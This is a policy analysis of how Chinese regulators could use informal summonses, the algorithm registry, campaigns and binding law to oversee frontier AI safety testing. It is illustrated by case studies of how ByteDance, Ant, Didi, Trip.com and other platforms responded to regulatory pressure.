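Some Chinese academics see the summons as more than an easy substitute for punishment. In *Practice Inspection and System Reflection of Internet Administrative Interview* (2024), Li Wenjuan and Wang Guohua analysed 265 texts about summonses over online content, recording who summoned whom, what prompted the meeting, what officials discussed, which strategy they used and what followed.

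Li and Wang interpret these cases through responsive regulation, a theory in which the regulator begins with persuasion and becomes tougher only if the company does not cooperate. Their model has several kinds of participant, strategies that vary by case, two-way communication, and penalties that escalate from the summons. The two-way communication would suit frontier AI, because officials and developers are both still learning how to test for dangerous capabilities. The threat of escalation is harder to reproduce, because no law punishes a developer for skipping a biological test.

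Zhang Feng (2018) makes a legal case for the summons in environmental protection in *环保约谈*. Zhang prefers enforcement through consultation to a purely adversarial process because pollution affects the public and is technically complex, and argues that a summons can help prevent harm. Environmental summonses can be warnings or reprimands. A frontier safety summons would ideally be a warning, given before anything has gone wrong.

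The environment ministry's 2014 rules were for summoning local governments that had neglected their duties. A similar approach to AI could put pressure on both a careless developer and the city that supports it. But summonses are an imperfect form of cooperation, because only the regulator can start the conversation and the other side cannot leave. Zhang also found that environmental summonses suffered from unbalanced participation, weak consultation and irregular procedure.

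### A hypothetical 30-day summons

Suppose the CAC summons the heads of five leading developers and tells them to test their best models for biological and cyber capabilities and report the results within 30 days.

Officials would have to specify which models to test, and they should include any that a company is about to release. They would also have to say whether to test with safeguards on or off. Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards off is more revealing, because users can remove them.

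The regulator could use existing tests. For biology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework already recommends two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. For cyber, officials could turn to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute. According to Zhang and colleagues, the institute evaluated 15 code-generating models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in a November 2025 report, and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code.

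A developer could run the question sets in a few days. Expert attempts to misuse the model would take longer, and a proper experiment comparing novices with and without the model's help would be hard to finish in a month. So the deadline would favour the quickest tests, which may be weak evidence of what a determined person could do with the model.

Most of the companies would probably comply, because testing costs little compared with training a frontier model and their rivals would face the same demand. But each company would decide how thoroughly to test its own model, and a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. Officials could compare the five reports, question any company whose results were far lower than those of similar models, and then ask independent engineers to repeat the test. Comparing the reports would not expose weak testing if all five companies had made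 equally little effort.

Suppose one report shows that an unreleased model gives a novice substantial help with a cyberattack. The CAC could ask the developer to delay the launch, add safeguards and return with new results. If the company agreed because it was concerned about its next filing, the informal approach would have worked well, and probably faster than any new regulation.

| Obligation | What the summons could achieve | What it would leave out |
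|---|---|---|
| Testing | One round of biological and cyber tests at five companies | Later models, other developers and tests for loss of control |
| Thresholds | A limit for this round, if officials set one before seeing the results | A lasting rule on what is too dangerous |
| Safeguards | Fixes after a bad result | Checks that the fixes still work months later |
| Incident reporting | Nothing | Any incident during or after the 30 days |
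| Withholding a model | An informal delay before launch | A legal power to refuse release, and any weights already online |

Officials could fill some of these gaps with further requests. They could, for instance, use a second summons to ask developers for thresholds and a third to ask for prompt incident reports. But they would have to remember to ask again every time a developer trained a new model.

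### Using the registry

The filing system could make that request routine. The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms created an online registry where developers must describe how they train and deploy an algorithm, including the datasets they use. They must also complete a security self-assessment. The public sees only a limited version of each entry. Officials reused the registry for deep synthesis and then for generative AI. Sheehan calls such tools "regulatory scaffolding" because each new rule can build on the last.

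Kwan Yee Ng argues that regulators could use this system to address frontier risks if they became concerned about them. For example, they could "plausibly" ask developers to cover the risk of AI helping people develop biological weapons in the self-assessments developers already submit. Zhang and colleagues also see the existing assessments as a foundation.

This is the most practical part of the optimistic case. A developer would face the question before launching each new public service, without waiting for a summons. Officials would receive the answers in a similar form every time and would not need a new agency. But the registry works because filing is compulsory, so the informal request would depend on a binding rule and, like that rule, would miss models used only internally.

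Self-assessment has its own weaknesses. Zhang Li (2025), in *自我评估工具的规制逻辑及其法治调适*, explains that regulators can set its terms, supervise it and enforce it, so it is no longer just internal management. The method is justified because it is efficient and the company knows its product best, but Zhang still wants due process and better remedies. A developer would need both if it objected to a badly designed biological test.

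Legislation might not reach further than informal pressure. According to Ng, two groups of Chinese experts have drafted model AI laws with special requirements for systems above a certain size, but both drafts exempt some open-source AI. If such exemptions were broad, a law could miss some open-weight models that a summons could cover.

### What officials would need

All of this assumes that regulators know what to ask. The Shanghai framework and TC260's list of dangerous behaviours give them a better starting point than they had a few years ago. But the CAC's core skill is controlling online content, so it would need biologists' help to question a developer about pathogens. Sheehan suggested in 2023 that the CAC's lead over other agencies might become less secure as AI regulation moved beyond content.

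Officials would also need to be able to check the answers. The code-model tests show that a state-affiliated institute can do some of this checking for cyber risks. In March 2026, though, Wang Jiangping was still calling for national evaluation standards and laboratories. Regulators will depend heavily on what developers report until they have both.

Officials would also have to want the answers. Xue, asked about China's role in global AI governance, said that "political will comes first". There are signs of that will among China's leaders. The Communist Party's leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, and Ng reports that the official study materials, which Xi co-edited, stressed forward-looking prevention. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

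The filing standard is less encouraging. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on self-assessments that told providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, but it contained no concrete tests for these risks. When the committee began turning the document into a national standard, the first draft, in May 2024, did not specify these risks. The final version of April 2025 kept the focus on content and other everyday harms. Officials may have thought that the frontier tests were not ready, but they did not add a question about dangerous capabilities even though they had a list of them, a registry and developers who were already filing.

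## The case that informal pressure is not enough without binding law

Sceptics argue that Chinese regulators act forcefully when the leadership is watching and otherwise avoid getting in the way of growth, which would explain why officials left dangerous capabilities out of the filing standard. If so, officials will rarely use informal tools in the quiet years before an accident, when developers most need to test. Most of the theory behind this view comes from studies of internet platforms, pollution control and political campaigns, so applying it to frontier AI is partly guesswork.

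### Angela Zhang's model

In autumn 2020, China abruptly switched from indulging its internet platforms to punishing them. *Agility Over Stability* (Angela Zhang, 2022) explains the reversal with a five-part model, abbreviated HAPPY. The last column of the table applies the model to frontier AI, which Zhang does not discuss.

| Part | Her claim | What it could mean for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
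| Hierarchy | Top leaders hold the power but lack specialist knowledge, so they delegate to agencies that answer upwards | An agency waits for a signal from Beijing before it delays an important model |
| Adaptable leaders | Priorities shift between growth, social stability and nationalism | Support for safety fades when competition with the United States gets fiercer |
| Parochial regulators | Agencies compete for control, pursue narrow goals and fear blame for taking the initiative | Nobody takes charge of biological risk |
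| Pliant firms | Companies obey orders while lobbying and exploiting gaps between agencies | A developer signs a pledge, then argues that its new model falls outside it |
| Yelp | Members of the public must complain loudly before leaders notice | Outsiders don't know that a developer skipped a test, so they don't complain |

Together, these parts make regulation swing between restraint and crackdown. While the leadership wants growth, regulators hold back and report little bad news to their superiors. Problems build up until a crisis reaches the leaders, who then mobilise every agency at once. The agencies tend to go too far because courts rarely restrain them. In an earlier version of the article, Angela Zhang (2021) compared this to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller that can only be fully on or fully off.

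She also applies the model to Covid-19. Officials in Wuhan ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks, and the country locked down only after central leaders decided to make the outbreak public. This is a worrying precedent for AI incident reporting, because the people who first learn of a dangerous incident may also have reasons to keep it quiet.

Informal regulation's reliance on public complaint is an even bigger problem. Merchants, drivers and couriers were angry with the platforms long before the crackdown, and that pressure eventually moved regulators to act. An AI model's untested biological capability has no victims until someone uses it, so the same kind of pressure would come too late.

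But the model explains a swing after the fact and doesn't predict how long a lax period will last. China's leaders have also called for AI safety oversight before any disaster, which is not how platform regulation began. If they keep calling for it, the same hierarchy that made regulators timid about platforms could make them demanding about AI.

### Campaign-style governance

In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* (2022), Xueguang Zhou finds a similar pattern long before the internet. In 1768 rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials correctly judged the cases to be isolated, but the emperor suspected them of hiding a rebellion and launched a nationwide hunt for its leaders. By November it was clear there was no rebellion, and he called off the hunt. He had been unable to tell whether his officials were quiet because nothing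 was wrong or because they were covering something up.

Zhou argues that campaigns and routine administration are rival ways of running the same state. A campaign suspends the rules and division of labour of routine administration so that leaders can concentrate attention and resources on one goal. Leaders turn to campaigns when a crisis overwhelms the routine system or reveals its failures, or when they want a policy change that the system is slow to make. They would launch a campaign in response to a bad result on a developer's internal test only if somebody told them about it.

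Campaigns are therefore short and intermittent, and Zhou expects them to lose force as they become routine. This is a concern for the Qinglang campaigns, which are now held every year. He also finds the penalties especially harsh and arbitrary, because their main purpose is to make an example of someone. But much of his evidence concerns campaigns against officials, so it applies only loosely to technology companies.

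Benjamin van Rooij's chapter *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) fits them better because it deals with the regulation of companies. Van Rooij describes long periods when inspections are few, sanctions are weak and the regulated firms have strong influence, followed by short bursts of tough enforcement. He finds campaigns in Western countries too. For frontier AI, the long lax periods are the main problem, because a developer can train and release several models between bursts, and each needs testing.

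Feng (2019), in *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward*, credits campaigns with helping to reduce smog. A summary of the essay adds that they can make up for the limits of regular policy when a task such as cleaning the air conflicts with economic growth targets. AI safety can also conflict with growth, so a campaign may sometimes be the only way to make officials put safety first.

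### Making frontier safety policies compulsory

Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for binding rules. They build it on the Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. TC260's guidelines for AI incidents already use the same phases.

| Phase | Aim | Measures for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make an emergency less likely | Set capability thresholds, plan safeguards for each one and open reporting channels to the government |
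| Monitoring and early warning | Detect danger early | Test models regularly, watch for suspicious use and look for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Limit the harm | Restrict or suspend the model, fix the fault and report it |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigate without assigning blame, update the safety policy and rehearse past incidents |

Frontier safety policies belong mainly to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare regular capability tests to seismic monitoring for early warning of earthquakes. The comparison is helpful, but China's earthquake agency does the seismic monitoring, whereas AI developers would do much of the capability testing themselves.

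The proposal would build on the existing filing system. Developers would have to submit a frontier safety policy with their documents on training data, labelling and monitoring, and the pre-launch assessment would also include tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy would name several capability thresholds above the model's current level and the extra safeguards required at each. Officials could set the thresholds themselves or, as California does, leave them to developers. A developer that had no policy or failed the tests would not get approval to launch, so the proposal goes further than Kwan Yee Ng's idea of adding a question to the self-assessments.

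The case for binding law rests on the poor record of voluntary promises. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge, including three Chinese ones, failed to publish the safety framework they had promised. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Even Anthropic, which published the first frontier safety policy in 2023, dropped a commitment in February 2026 to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

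A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. A binding rule would remove that risk among Chinese developers, because all of them would have to pause on the same terms. But it would not bind American competitors, and officials who worry about falling behind the United States might hesitate to enforce it.

Zhang and colleagues accept that safety policies work best against risks people can foresee and measure. They also warn that companies may underreport what they find and government rules may be too rigid. They would start with the filing requirements, but they think a national law would give the system a "sturdier legal foundation" than standards alone.

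### Draft laws and the summons

That legal foundation is still thin. The Legal 500 guide *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 gives companies no detailed duties.

China has no official AI bill, so scholars have drafted their own. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led work on a model law that would create a dedicated AI regulator, require licences for high-risk AI activities and set separate duties for foundation models (large models that others build on). Providers would also have to assess risks before and during deployment. A rival draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would regulate AI according to risk, with closer governance of advanced systems and more comprehensive liability rules.

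Neither draft has legal force, but the model law's licence comes closest to a power to stop a dangerous release. The law's dedicated regulator would also address the parochialism that Angela Zhang describes, because one agency would clearly be to blame if nobody had checked a model for biological risks.

Chinese regulators have already shown that they are willing to use binding rules to require outside review of some AI projects. In March 2026 they issued trial rules that require organisations to set up ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks. Some projects, including highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings and models with a significant impact on public opinion, may also need a review by external experts. Those categories don't include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

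Several laws already authorise the summons, so it needs a different kind of reform. Its weakness is loose procedure, which Kitson Ng's proposed deadlines, audits and escalation triggers would tighten. Zhang Li's call for due process in self-assessments could also apply to the summons.

For frontier AI, these ideas would turn an open-ended talk into a written demand that specifies the model, the test and the deadline. Independent engineers would check the result. A developer that thought the test was badly designed could object in writing, but if it did nothing, officials would have to open an investigation. This would make the summons a little slower, but developers could no longer use it to stall.

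### How the AI-companion rules changed

Formal rule-making also gives companies a chance to argue back. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI that imitates human personality and forms emotional bonds with users. The draft caused "heated discussion" in China's AI community, according to Geopolitechs.

The biggest complaint was about training data. Existing standards let companies train on users' conversations by default if users can reach the opt-out within four clicks. The draft required each user's separate consent. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a critique by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large securities firm, who expected AI companies to object collectively because good training data was already scarce. Singer and Sheehan (2026) predicted in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About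 Them* that officials might soften or remove the requirement.

Officials did soften the draft rules. The table compares descriptions of the draft by ChinAI and by Singer and Sheehan with the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary of the final April 2026 rules, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| Issue | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with humans, which could have covered nearly all chatbots | Ongoing emotional interaction only; customer service, work assistants, education and research are exempt |
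| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Children | A guardian's permission for emotional companionship services | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; a guardian's consent for other services if the child is under 14 |
| Political values | Training data must reflect core socialist values | Training data must still comply with them |

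The consultation loosened the rules on scope and data, which mattered most to companies' business. But the political requirement stayed, and one protection for children became stricter.

It is uncertain how much of this was the companies' doing. Singer and Sheehan thought CAC officials presumably knew the consent requirement would hurt China's competitiveness, so the officials might have changed it without lobbying. Companies can also resist less formal demands. ChinAI cites a report that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data for a national credit-scoring scheme. The advantage of formal rule-making is that outsiders can see what changed by comparing the draft with the final text, which they usually can't do after a private summons.

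Consultation can also remove the provisions that frontier safety would most need. According to *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), the April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules covered everything from development to public service. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun (2023) report that the final version followed public comments in exempting research, development and internal use that companies do not offer to the public. Because of that exemption, the rules do not cover unreleased models. The accounting firm PwC (2023) notes that officials also deleted fines and an order to stop providing the service from the penalty clause.

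### What a law would add

Chinese laws are often vague, and the agencies that run informal campaigns would also enforce any new statute. A law would have to add something those agencies cannot already get by asking.

Binding law could give companies written duties, but the companion rules show how imprecise such duties can be. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), two Chinese scholars, argue that the final text of those rules still needs better definitions and does not make clear which companies it regulates. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and risk tests in advance.

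Chinese regulators usually deal with vagueness by putting the details in technical standards. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, suggested three criteria for deciding when a chatbot is having an "emotional interaction", any two of which would be enough: it actively recognises the user's emotions, changes its answers accordingly, and writes in a structured, empathetic style. "Dangerous capability" would need a similar definition, which TC260 could update as models improved without waiting for the legislature.

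A law's biggest contribution would probably be continuity. Under the companion rules, a provider must assess safety before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial CAC offices review the reports every year. A similar rule for frontier AI would require new tests for every new model, even if officials in Beijing didn't request them. Officials might still neglect to check the results, just as China regulated its platforms lightly for years despite having an anti-monopoly law.

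Penalties are a smaller advantage of binding law than they might seem. The largest fine that the companion rules themselves create is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Yet when the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, they prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots, as Caixin's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports. Tencent had already removed its companion bots on 30 June, according to Maynard's *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*.

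Companies that size had little reason to fear a $30,000 fine. They probably acted because they need the regulators' goodwill, which is also why a summons works. The written rules added a common demand and a date that everyone knew in advance. But removing a chatbot's persona costs far less than holding back a flagship model, so a frontier law would need heavier penalties, and those in the Cybersecurity Law are a better model.

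Independent review would add the least. Angela Zhang notes that companies in China can challenge regulators in court but few do, and that agencies there rarely face judicial oversight. She contrasts this with the United States, where a judge dismissed two antitrust cases against Facebook in June 2021 despite strong public pressure to regulate large technology companies. A Chinese developer with a right to contest a badly designed test would probably not exercise it.

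A law would not necessarily end arbitrary campaigns either. *Governance by uncertainty* (van der Kamp, 2023), a study of environmental enforcement, describes a state that invests in stable, rule-based institutions but also launches sudden campaigns in which it oversteps its own laws.

### Using informal tools to enforce written duties

The two cases can be combined. Article 29 of the companion rules provides for summonses on much the same terms as the Cybersecurity Law, and requires the provider to cooperate with inspections. Campaigns can also enforce written duties. In April 2026, the CAC launched one against AI services that had failed to complete their filing or label their content, among other breaches.

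A written duty would have made the hypothetical 30-day summons much stronger. Every developer would already have to test each new frontier model, so officials could limit summonses to those that had missed a test or done it badly. They could name the breach and threaten a specific penalty. An annual campaign could check the whole industry's test records, and engineers at a guided forum could propose thresholds for the next standard.

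Informal tools would also cover the period before a rule takes effect. The companion rules took effect 200 days after their draft was published.

This combination still depends on a written duty, which is the sceptics' main point, but it also gives the agencies a quick way to enforce that duty. For it to work, the duty to test would have to begin before release, while the developer still had sole control of the weights. A frontier rule limited to public services, like the existing rules, would miss a model that a company was still developing or using only in-house.

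## How fast and how fully platform firms complied

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all develop AI models, but they began as internet platforms and have long experience of summonses. Platforms' past responses to informal pressure are therefore the best available guide to how AI developers would respond. The table covers nine cases from 2018 to 2026.

| Case | Demand and deadline | What happened, and when | Threat behind the demand |
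|---|---|---|---|
| Toutiao's joke app, 10 April 2018 | Close the app permanently, at once | Closed the same day; apology the next morning; a similar app by July | A download ban on the company's main news app, already in force |
| Ant Group's listing, 2 November 2020 | Accept bank-style limits; no public order to cancel | The stock exchange suspended the listing the next day | The exchange's power to stop the listing |
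| Ant's restructuring, 26 December 2020 | Five changes to its business; a plan "as soon as possible" | Plan ready after 107 days; work nearly finished in July 2023 | Licences, fines and the stalled listing |
| 34 platforms, 13 April 2021 | Inspect themselves and correct violations within a month | All pledged within three days; at least one kept up a banned practice | Alibaba's 18.2 billion yuan fine three days earlier; inspections to follow |
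| Didi's listing, June 2021 | Reported suggestion to delay; no public deadline | Listed anyway | None visible beforehand; an investigation two days after listing |
| Blocked links, September 2021 | Stop blocking rivals' links by 17 September | WeChat opened links in one-to-one chats on the day, but not in groups | Unspecified legal measures |
| Food delivery, May and July 2025 | Compete rationally and protect riders and consumers; no reported deadline | Regulators still monitoring subsidies in September; a wider summons in February 2026 | General competition and pricing law |
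| Ctrip's hotel business, August and September 2025 | End exclusive deals and interference with prices | No substantive progress until a national fine in July 2026 | Local regulators at first, then a national investigation |
| Train tickets, early 2026 | Drop paid "speed-up" packages and priority claims | Regulators criticised similar sales practices in March and June | A promise of stepped-up enforcement |

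### Toutiao and the joke app

ByteDance reacted fastest in April 2018, when regulators objected to vulgar content on its apps. On 4 April the broadcasting regulator ordered a rectification of Toutiao, the company's news app. The following Monday, app stores removed Toutiao on official orders. On Tuesday the regulator told ByteDance to shut its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, permanently. According to the order, which Global Voices' *No Laughing Matter* (2018) translates, officials had noticed the joke app while supervising Toutiao's rectification. ByteDance shut the app, which had more than 17 million monthly users, that same day, according to Sixth Tone's *The Last Laugh*.

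ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, posted an apology at about four the next morning. He promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and to promote more material from official media. Later that day Toutiao closed five of its own channels, including those for jokes and funny pictures.

ByteDance had good reason to comply quickly. BloombergQuint's *China Freezes Out Tencent, Toutiao Apps as Crackdown Widens* (2018) cites local reports that the download ban on Toutiao would last three weeks. Mo's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018) quotes an analyst who expected the crackdown to cost ByteDance advertising revenue.

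But ByteDance had been through something similar less than four months earlier. In December 2017 Beijing's internet regulator suspended six Toutiao channels for 24 hours over pornographic content, Xinhua's *China punishes news apps for spreading porn* (2017) reported. Toutiao responded by suspending more than 1,000 accounts and adding a channel to celebrate Xi Jinping's "New Era", according to Radio Free Asia's *Two Chinese News Apps Suspended, One Starts a Channel*. In the April apology, which Bandurski translated in *Tech shame in the new era* (2018), Zhang Yiming admitted that regulators had guided the company for years and that it had not properly corrected its problems.

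In July 2018 ByteDance launched Pipixia, a joke app with a logo and functions similar to those of the banned one. *Bytedance's Reboot of Banned Jokes App Brings in 700,000 Users* (Zhao, 2018) cites a person close to the company who said the same team worked on it. ByteDance promised stricter content management, and the regulator had objected to vulgarity, not to jokes, so the new app was not necessarily defiant. But it shows how a company can obey an order to close a product and still keep most of what it had built.

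Regulators acted again in November, when Beijing's cultural enforcement agency found 16 pornographic articles on one Toutiao channel and stopped its updates for a month, according to TechNode (2018). Caixin's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025) reports that the CAC penalised Toutiao in September 2025 over its list of trending topics. By the next day, Toutiao had announced a task force, a broad self-review and tighter rules for the list, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Jinri Toutiao pledges tighter oversight after China rebuke* (2025).

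Sixteen articles are very few for an app with over 120 million users, and no platform that large can keep out everything officials dislike. Even so, ByteDance has been much better at carrying out specific orders than at preventing further violations.

### Ant and Didi

Regulators also tried to influence two share listings, with opposite results. On Monday 2 November 2020, the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, co-founder of Ant Group. Ant planned to list that Thursday in a $35 billion offering. Fortune (2020) reported that the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on Tuesday. Because the exchange made the decision, we can't tell whether Ant would have complied.

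The summons may not have been the main reason Ant's listing was suspended. Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites both the meeting and a change in financial technology regulation. The China Project's *Ant Group IPO suspended after Jack Ma criticizes regulators* (2020) links the regulatory change to new microlending restrictions, announced the day before, which observers expected to hurt Ant's valuation severely. The exchange might have stopped the listing over those rules even if nobody had summoned Ma.

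Didi, the ride-hailing company, was freer to ignore officials. Angela Zhang cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese regulators suggested Didi delay its New York listing. Didi went ahead at the end of June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation, and in July 2022 it fined the company just over 8 billion yuan.

Didi may have taken a suggestion as advice it was free to reject. More importantly, Chinese officials could directly stop a listing in Shanghai but not one in New York, so they could only punish Didi afterwards.

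Ant's restructuring went far more slowly than the suspension of its listing. The People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* lists five demands that regulators made on 26 December 2020, without setting a deadline for any of them. Ant had to return to its origins in payments, get a licence for personal credit reporting, form a financial holding company, correct its lending and insurance businesses, and follow the rules on securities and funds.

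Ant announced on 12 April 2021 that it had finished its plan. In June 2022 the central bank accepted its application to form the holding company, according to sources quoted by Daily Sabah (2022). In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.123 billion yuan. They also announced that platform companies had corrected most of the outstanding problems in their financial businesses, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). Caixin's *Ant Group Hit With $984 Million Fine as Years-Long Overhaul Wraps Up* (2023) noted that Ant still had to settle how it would get its holding-company licence.

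Regulators caused some of the delay. They decided when to accept the application, and they had promised to pace the work so that Ant's users would not notice any disruption. But the changes were also expensive. According to S&P Global, Ant's new consumer-finance company had to fund at least 30% of its loans itself and bear the default risk on them, compared with about 2% in June 2020. Caixin (2025) reported that by May 2025 Ant's valuation had fallen by more than half since the halted listing.

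Ant is the best evidence that Chinese regulators can make a powerful company change how it earns money. They needed nearly three years, several meetings, new lending rules and a large fine to do it.

### Thirty-four pledges in three days

SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan on 10 April 2021 for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Three days later, SAMR, the CAC and the tax authority called in 34 platforms. Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) lists them and translates the official account of the meeting. Officials singled out "choose one from two", the practice of punishing merchants who also sell through a rival, and wanted Alibaba's case to serve as a warning. The same three agencies had held a similar meeting in November 2020, so this was at least their second attempt.

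The companies had a month to inspect themselves and correct what they found, according to the Financial Times' *China tech groups given a month to fix antitrust practices*. They then had to promise publicly to obey the rules, after which the market regulator (SAMR) would carry out its own inspections. The promises came well before the month was up. Twelve companies had published theirs by Wednesday (Caixin, *Meituan, ByteDance Pledge to Comply With China’s Antitrust Laws*, 2021), and SAMR had posted all 34 by Friday (Caixin, *China’s Market Regulator Publishes Tech Firms’ Vows of Virtue*, 2021).

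No large platform could have reviewed its merchant contracts, data handling and taxes in three days. The companies pledged future compliance before they had finished looking for violations.

The wording of the pledges also left room for argument. Meituan, the food-delivery company, promised not to make merchants choose between platforms "through unreasonable means", so it could still argue that its means were reasonable. SAMR opened a formal investigation of Meituan in the same quarter, according to Clifford Chance's *Antitrust in China and across the region* (2021), and fined it 3.44 billion yuan that October. This doesn't prove that Meituan broke its pledge, because the fine may have concerned earlier conduct.

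The travel site Ctrip, one of the 34 firms, has a worse record. *A Costly Trip*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May of the July 2026 penalty against Ctrip's owner, Trip.com Group, dates much of the conduct to 2020. The company made hotels in its top tier work with it exclusively and stopped others from charging less elsewhere. Officials in Guizhou still found exclusive deals in August 2025, more than four years after Ctrip had promised to obey the law.

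The 34 companies had also been warned against "closed systems". In September 2021 MIIT followed up by telling the largest platforms to stop blocking links to one another's services by the 17th. Tencent met the deadline by announcing that day that users of WeChat, its messaging app, could open outside links in one-to-one chats. It did not yet allow this in group chats, which would have helped its rivals more because a single shopping link there can reach hundreds of people.

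### Food delivery, hotels and train tickets

Since 2025 regulators have relied on repeated talks to restrain several kinds of competition. SAMR summoned JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba's delivery service Ele.me in May 2025 over problems in food delivery. It met them again in July to call for rational competition, and in September it was still watching for prices distorted by subsidies, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). The wider summons of February 2026 may have been about New Year giveaways for AI products, so it is weaker evidence that the delivery war was continuing.

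The results of a Beijing inspection in March are more informative. Caixin's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026) names the companies behind problems that a trade report of the same meeting had left anonymous. Alibaba's Taobao Instant Commerce had added merchants to promotions and changed their prices without permission. Caixin's opinion article *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes one case in which forced discounts left a merchant with 1.25 yuan for a plate of dumplings that normally cost 18 yuan.

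These talks test the optimists' argument that companies will obey more readily when their rivals face the same demand. SAMR put the same demand to the three main delivery companies and still had to repeat it within about two months. The demand's vagueness may have been part of the problem. "Rational competition" has no obvious measure, so each company could blame the others for the subsidies and keep its own. Regulators have since tried to be more precise by listing 49 prohibited practices in eight categories.

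The hotel case was different because Trip.com could hide the pressure it put on hotels. It did not always write exclusivity into its contracts. Instead, it could rank loyal hotels higher in search results and demote disloyal ones. Automated tools tracked prices on competing platforms and lowered a hotel's price on Trip.com, sometimes without the hotel's consent. Contracts alone would not have shown much of this. SAMR established it by inspecting the company's offices, analysing more than 10,000 gigabytes of data, studying the code and consulting technical experts.

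Train ticketing should have been an easier case. Many travel apps sell packages that supposedly speed up a booking when a train is full, though China's state railway company has repeatedly warned that these add-ons cannot bypass its official queue. Early in 2026, Beijing's market regulator told 12 ticketing platforms to stop suggesting that customers could pay for priority and to remove products with suspected false advertising, according to TechNode.

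In March Beijing officials criticised such packages again. On 11 June SAMR, the CAC and the railway regulator summoned seven companies over fake acceleration fees and other practices (Caixin, *Regulators Summon Trip.com, Meituan Over Train Ticket Sales Practices*, 2026). Six of them had attended the earlier Beijing meeting: Trip.com, Meituan, Tongcheng, Qunar, Fliggy and the booking app Gaotie Manager.

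### Why some changes came faster

One simple explanation is that companies quickly make easy, visible changes and delay those that would reduce their revenue or weaken their market position. Most of the record fits this explanation. Apologies, pledges and task forces appeared within days, while Ant's lending business and Ctrip's exclusive deals took years to change.

Two cases fit the pattern less well. ByteDance closed Neihan Duanzi in less than a day, even though the app was popular. The order was clear, and anyone could check compliance by trying to open the app. ByteDance also wanted to save Toutiao, a more valuable app that was already missing from the app stores. A company will apparently give up a valuable product overnight if officials specify exactly which one and are already withholding something worth more.

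The ticket packages are the opposite case. A company could remove a misleading button in an afternoon, and an inspector could check the result on a phone. Easy checks were not enough to make the companies clean up their sales practices quickly, probably because the packages earned money and the likely penalty was another meeting.

Cost matters, but companies seem to weigh it against what they expect regulators to do next. It also matters how precise the demand is. Officials told ByteDance which app to close, but left Meituan to decide what counted as unreasonable and let Tencent open its links in stages.

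### The talk and the fine

Most of the quick responses came alongside a measure harsher than a summons, so they don't show what a summons can do on its own. The 34 platforms made their pledges less than a week after Alibaba's record fine, and ByteDance apologised during a download ban. Toutiao announced its task force in September 2025, after the CAC had penalised it.

Ctrip offers the best comparison, because officials applied different kinds of pressure to the same company over the same practices. The two local summonses in 2025 produced little, as Ng found. SAMR announced its investigation on 14 January 2026 (Li, 2026, *SAMR launches probe into Trip.com over suspected market dominance abuse*). In March, Beijing officials still listed the company's price-adjustment tool as a problem, though their inspections may have found it before SAMR stepped in. When the penalty came on 25 July, Trip.com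 accepted the decision the same day and announced 19 corrective measures, including ending the exclusive deals and removing the price tools.

Trip.com's fine was 7.5% of its 2025 turnover in China, compared with 4% for Alibaba and 3% for Meituan in 2021. After almost a year of little change, Trip.com produced a detailed plan in less than a day, so it had probably known for some time what regulators wanted.

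This comparison is flawed because the talks were local, and the company may have responded to SAMR's rank as much as to its fine. The food-delivery case suggests that rank alone is not enough, since SAMR itself held those talks without announcing a penalty and had to hold them again.

The record also overrepresents failures. A company that fixes a problem after one private conversation gives regulators no reason to summon it again, and journalists may never hear of it. Nobody outside the agencies can calculate how often a single talk works. The public cases support the narrower conclusion that when a talk failed, regulators often held another before imposing a penalty.

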